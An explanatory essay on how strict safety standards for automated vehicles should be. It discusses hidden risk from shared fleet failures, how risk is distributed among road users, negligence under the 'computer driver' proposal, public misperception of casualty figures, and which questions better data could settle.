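Suppose a fleet causes 80 deaths in a normal year, but has a 1% chance each year of a shared failure that kills 2,000 more people. Its long-run average is 100 deaths a year. But there is about a 95% chance that the failure won't happen in the first five years, so the fleet's record would probably show only 80 deaths a year. This hidden risk is a strong reason to ask a company how it tests updates, limits their release and reverses them. It is a weaker reason to demand fewer ordinary crashes, because a fleet could have very few of those and still be vulnerable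 to a shared failure.

Automated driving can also raise the risk to some people while lowering the average. Koopman and Widen quote an example in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, saving 900 lives overall. They also cite a European Commission ethics report, which recommends that no category of road user face a higher risk of harm, even if total harm falls.

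That principle protects people who get little benefit from the cars, but it is hard to apply to very small groups. If a change saves 900 lives and causes one more death among motorcyclists, a strict interpretation would forbid it. A regulator also could not tell from one death whether the risk had increased. It would usually make more sense to require the company to find and reduce the extra risk, and to restrict the cars if it could not.

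Waymo's low rates of injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists give no sign that risk has shifted onto them, but its published figures do not list road workers separately.

Another common objection is that cyclists, unlike robotaxi passengers, have not consented to the risk from these cars. They have not consented to the risk from drunk or tired drivers either, so this objection does not by itself favour human drivers. It is much stronger if a company uses cars that are more dangerous than human drivers in order to improve them. Today's road users then bear an extra risk for the benefit of future ones, who may never receive that benefit if the technology fails to improve. Kalra and Groves's 10% policy avoids this problem on average, provided the company knows its cars are safer.

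A company also chooses how its cars behave and profits from them. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its driver-assistance software could take them through stop signs without fully stopping. Many people do the same thing, but Tesla's engineers made that choice in advance for thousands of cars rather than just their own.

A company's control over the design of its automated cars is a better reason for a stricter standard than the profit it makes from them. One software change can prevent the same mistake in every car, so it is reasonable to expect the company to make changes that would be impractical for an individual driver. Profit does not seem enough to justify a stricter standard, since taxi and haulage companies also make money from driving that can kill people.

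A company has a weaker excuse for a brief lapse than a human driver does. If a careful person looks away for a second and hits someone, there may be little reason to expect her to do it again, but when an automated driving system fails to notice a pedestrian, the cause may still be present in every other car that uses the system. This justifies a more thorough investigation and correction, but it does not make the injury worse than one caused by a person.

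### A good record does not excuse a bad decision

Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk while its owner sleeps inside. A human driver who did this without a good excuse would probably be negligent. Under their "computer driver" proposal, the manufacturer would be responsible in the same way, even if its cars caused half as many deaths as human drivers do. They argue that saving 1,000 lives does not excuse someone for killing another person.

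This is persuasive as an argument about responsibility for the death. The pedestrian's family has lost just as much whether a person or an ADS was driving, and other people's improved safety does not compensate them.

But the argument does not show that the fleet should stop operating. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths over a certain distance and an automated fleet causes 50, ten of them by running red lights. The families of those ten victims should each have a claim, but replacing the fleet with human drivers would lead to 50 more deaths. Similarly, a hospital with unusually good results still owes compensation for a careless operation, but it usually does not have to close.

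Koopman and Widen go further when they include "vanishingly small instances" of negligent driving among their criteria for acceptable safety. This is a sensible goal for engineers, because a fleet that repeatedly runs red lights probably has a fault they can fix. But it would be stricter than anything required of human drivers if the cars had to meet it before they could be used at all.

They also argue that a company should not ignore a crash just because another driver was mostly at fault. In one example, based on a real robotaxi crash, an automated car turns left because it predicts that an oncoming driver will turn as well. The other driver is speeding and goes straight. The automated car then stops in that driver's path, and they collide. A careful person might have waited until the other car had passed. Expecting the automated car to wait holds it to the ordinary human standard, since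 careful drivers allow for other people's mistakes.

### Are people judged too leniently?

People seem unfair to machines partly because they tolerate so much dangerous human driving. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a British survey in which 92% of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402, less than half the official figure. People who don't know how much harm human drivers cause may see little reason to replace them with machines.

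In the government's workshops, most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. Drivers may know more about driving, but they also have an interest in believing that people drive well. Several rural non-drivers changed their minds after seeing the casualty figures, and one mentioned hearing almost every day about crashes on a nearby main road.

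A participant in Leicester who does not drive said it would seem unreasonable to ban everyone from driving after one crash, and that automated cars should get "that same chance". The comparison has limits, because a person who loses a licence may also lose a job, while a company can often pause a service until it has fixed the fault. But stopping the service also affects passengers, and workshop participants recognised that automated public transport could help people find work if their health prevents them from driving.

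If a stricter rule is unfair, it is unfair to the people who lose a useful service, to those whom human drivers injure in the meantime, or perhaps to the company, but not to the machine. Any difference in treatment needs a reason related to risk. Many cars may share the same fault, which is a good reason to demand more testing from a company than from a learner driver. But it does not justify treating one harmless traffic violation by an ADS as worse than the same violation by a person, unless the violation suggests that other cars will repeat it.

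Regulators could also narrow the gap without accepting more dangerous machines by expecting more of human drivers. One rural driver in the workshops thought the casualty figures supported continuing education for all drivers. Stricter enforcement against speeding and drunk driving is another option.

### Which disagreements could data settle?

Much of the dispute over waiting is about facts that researchers could establish. If every company published its driverless mileage, researchers could compare each company's crash rate with that of human drivers on similar roads. Detailed crash records could show whether particular groups face a higher risk. Regulators could also compare how quickly systems improve with and without driverless operation on public roads, but this would be difficult because companies differ in so many other ways.

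Researchers could also study whether serious crashes have a lasting effect on public trust. Shariff and colleagues cite American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in an automated vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, shortly after the Tempe crash. Waymo now provides more than 500,000 rides a week, so many people came to use its cars despite the early public fear. Most experiments on acceptance and blame took place before people could easily try a robotaxi, and researchers could now repeat them with regular passengers.

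Better data would not settle how to distribute the remaining risk. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over a given distance, including five children near schools. Over the same distance, one automated system would kill 50 people, including two children near schools, and a second would kill 45, including eight children near schools. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible would choose the second system, while someone who thinks no group should become less safe would choose the first.
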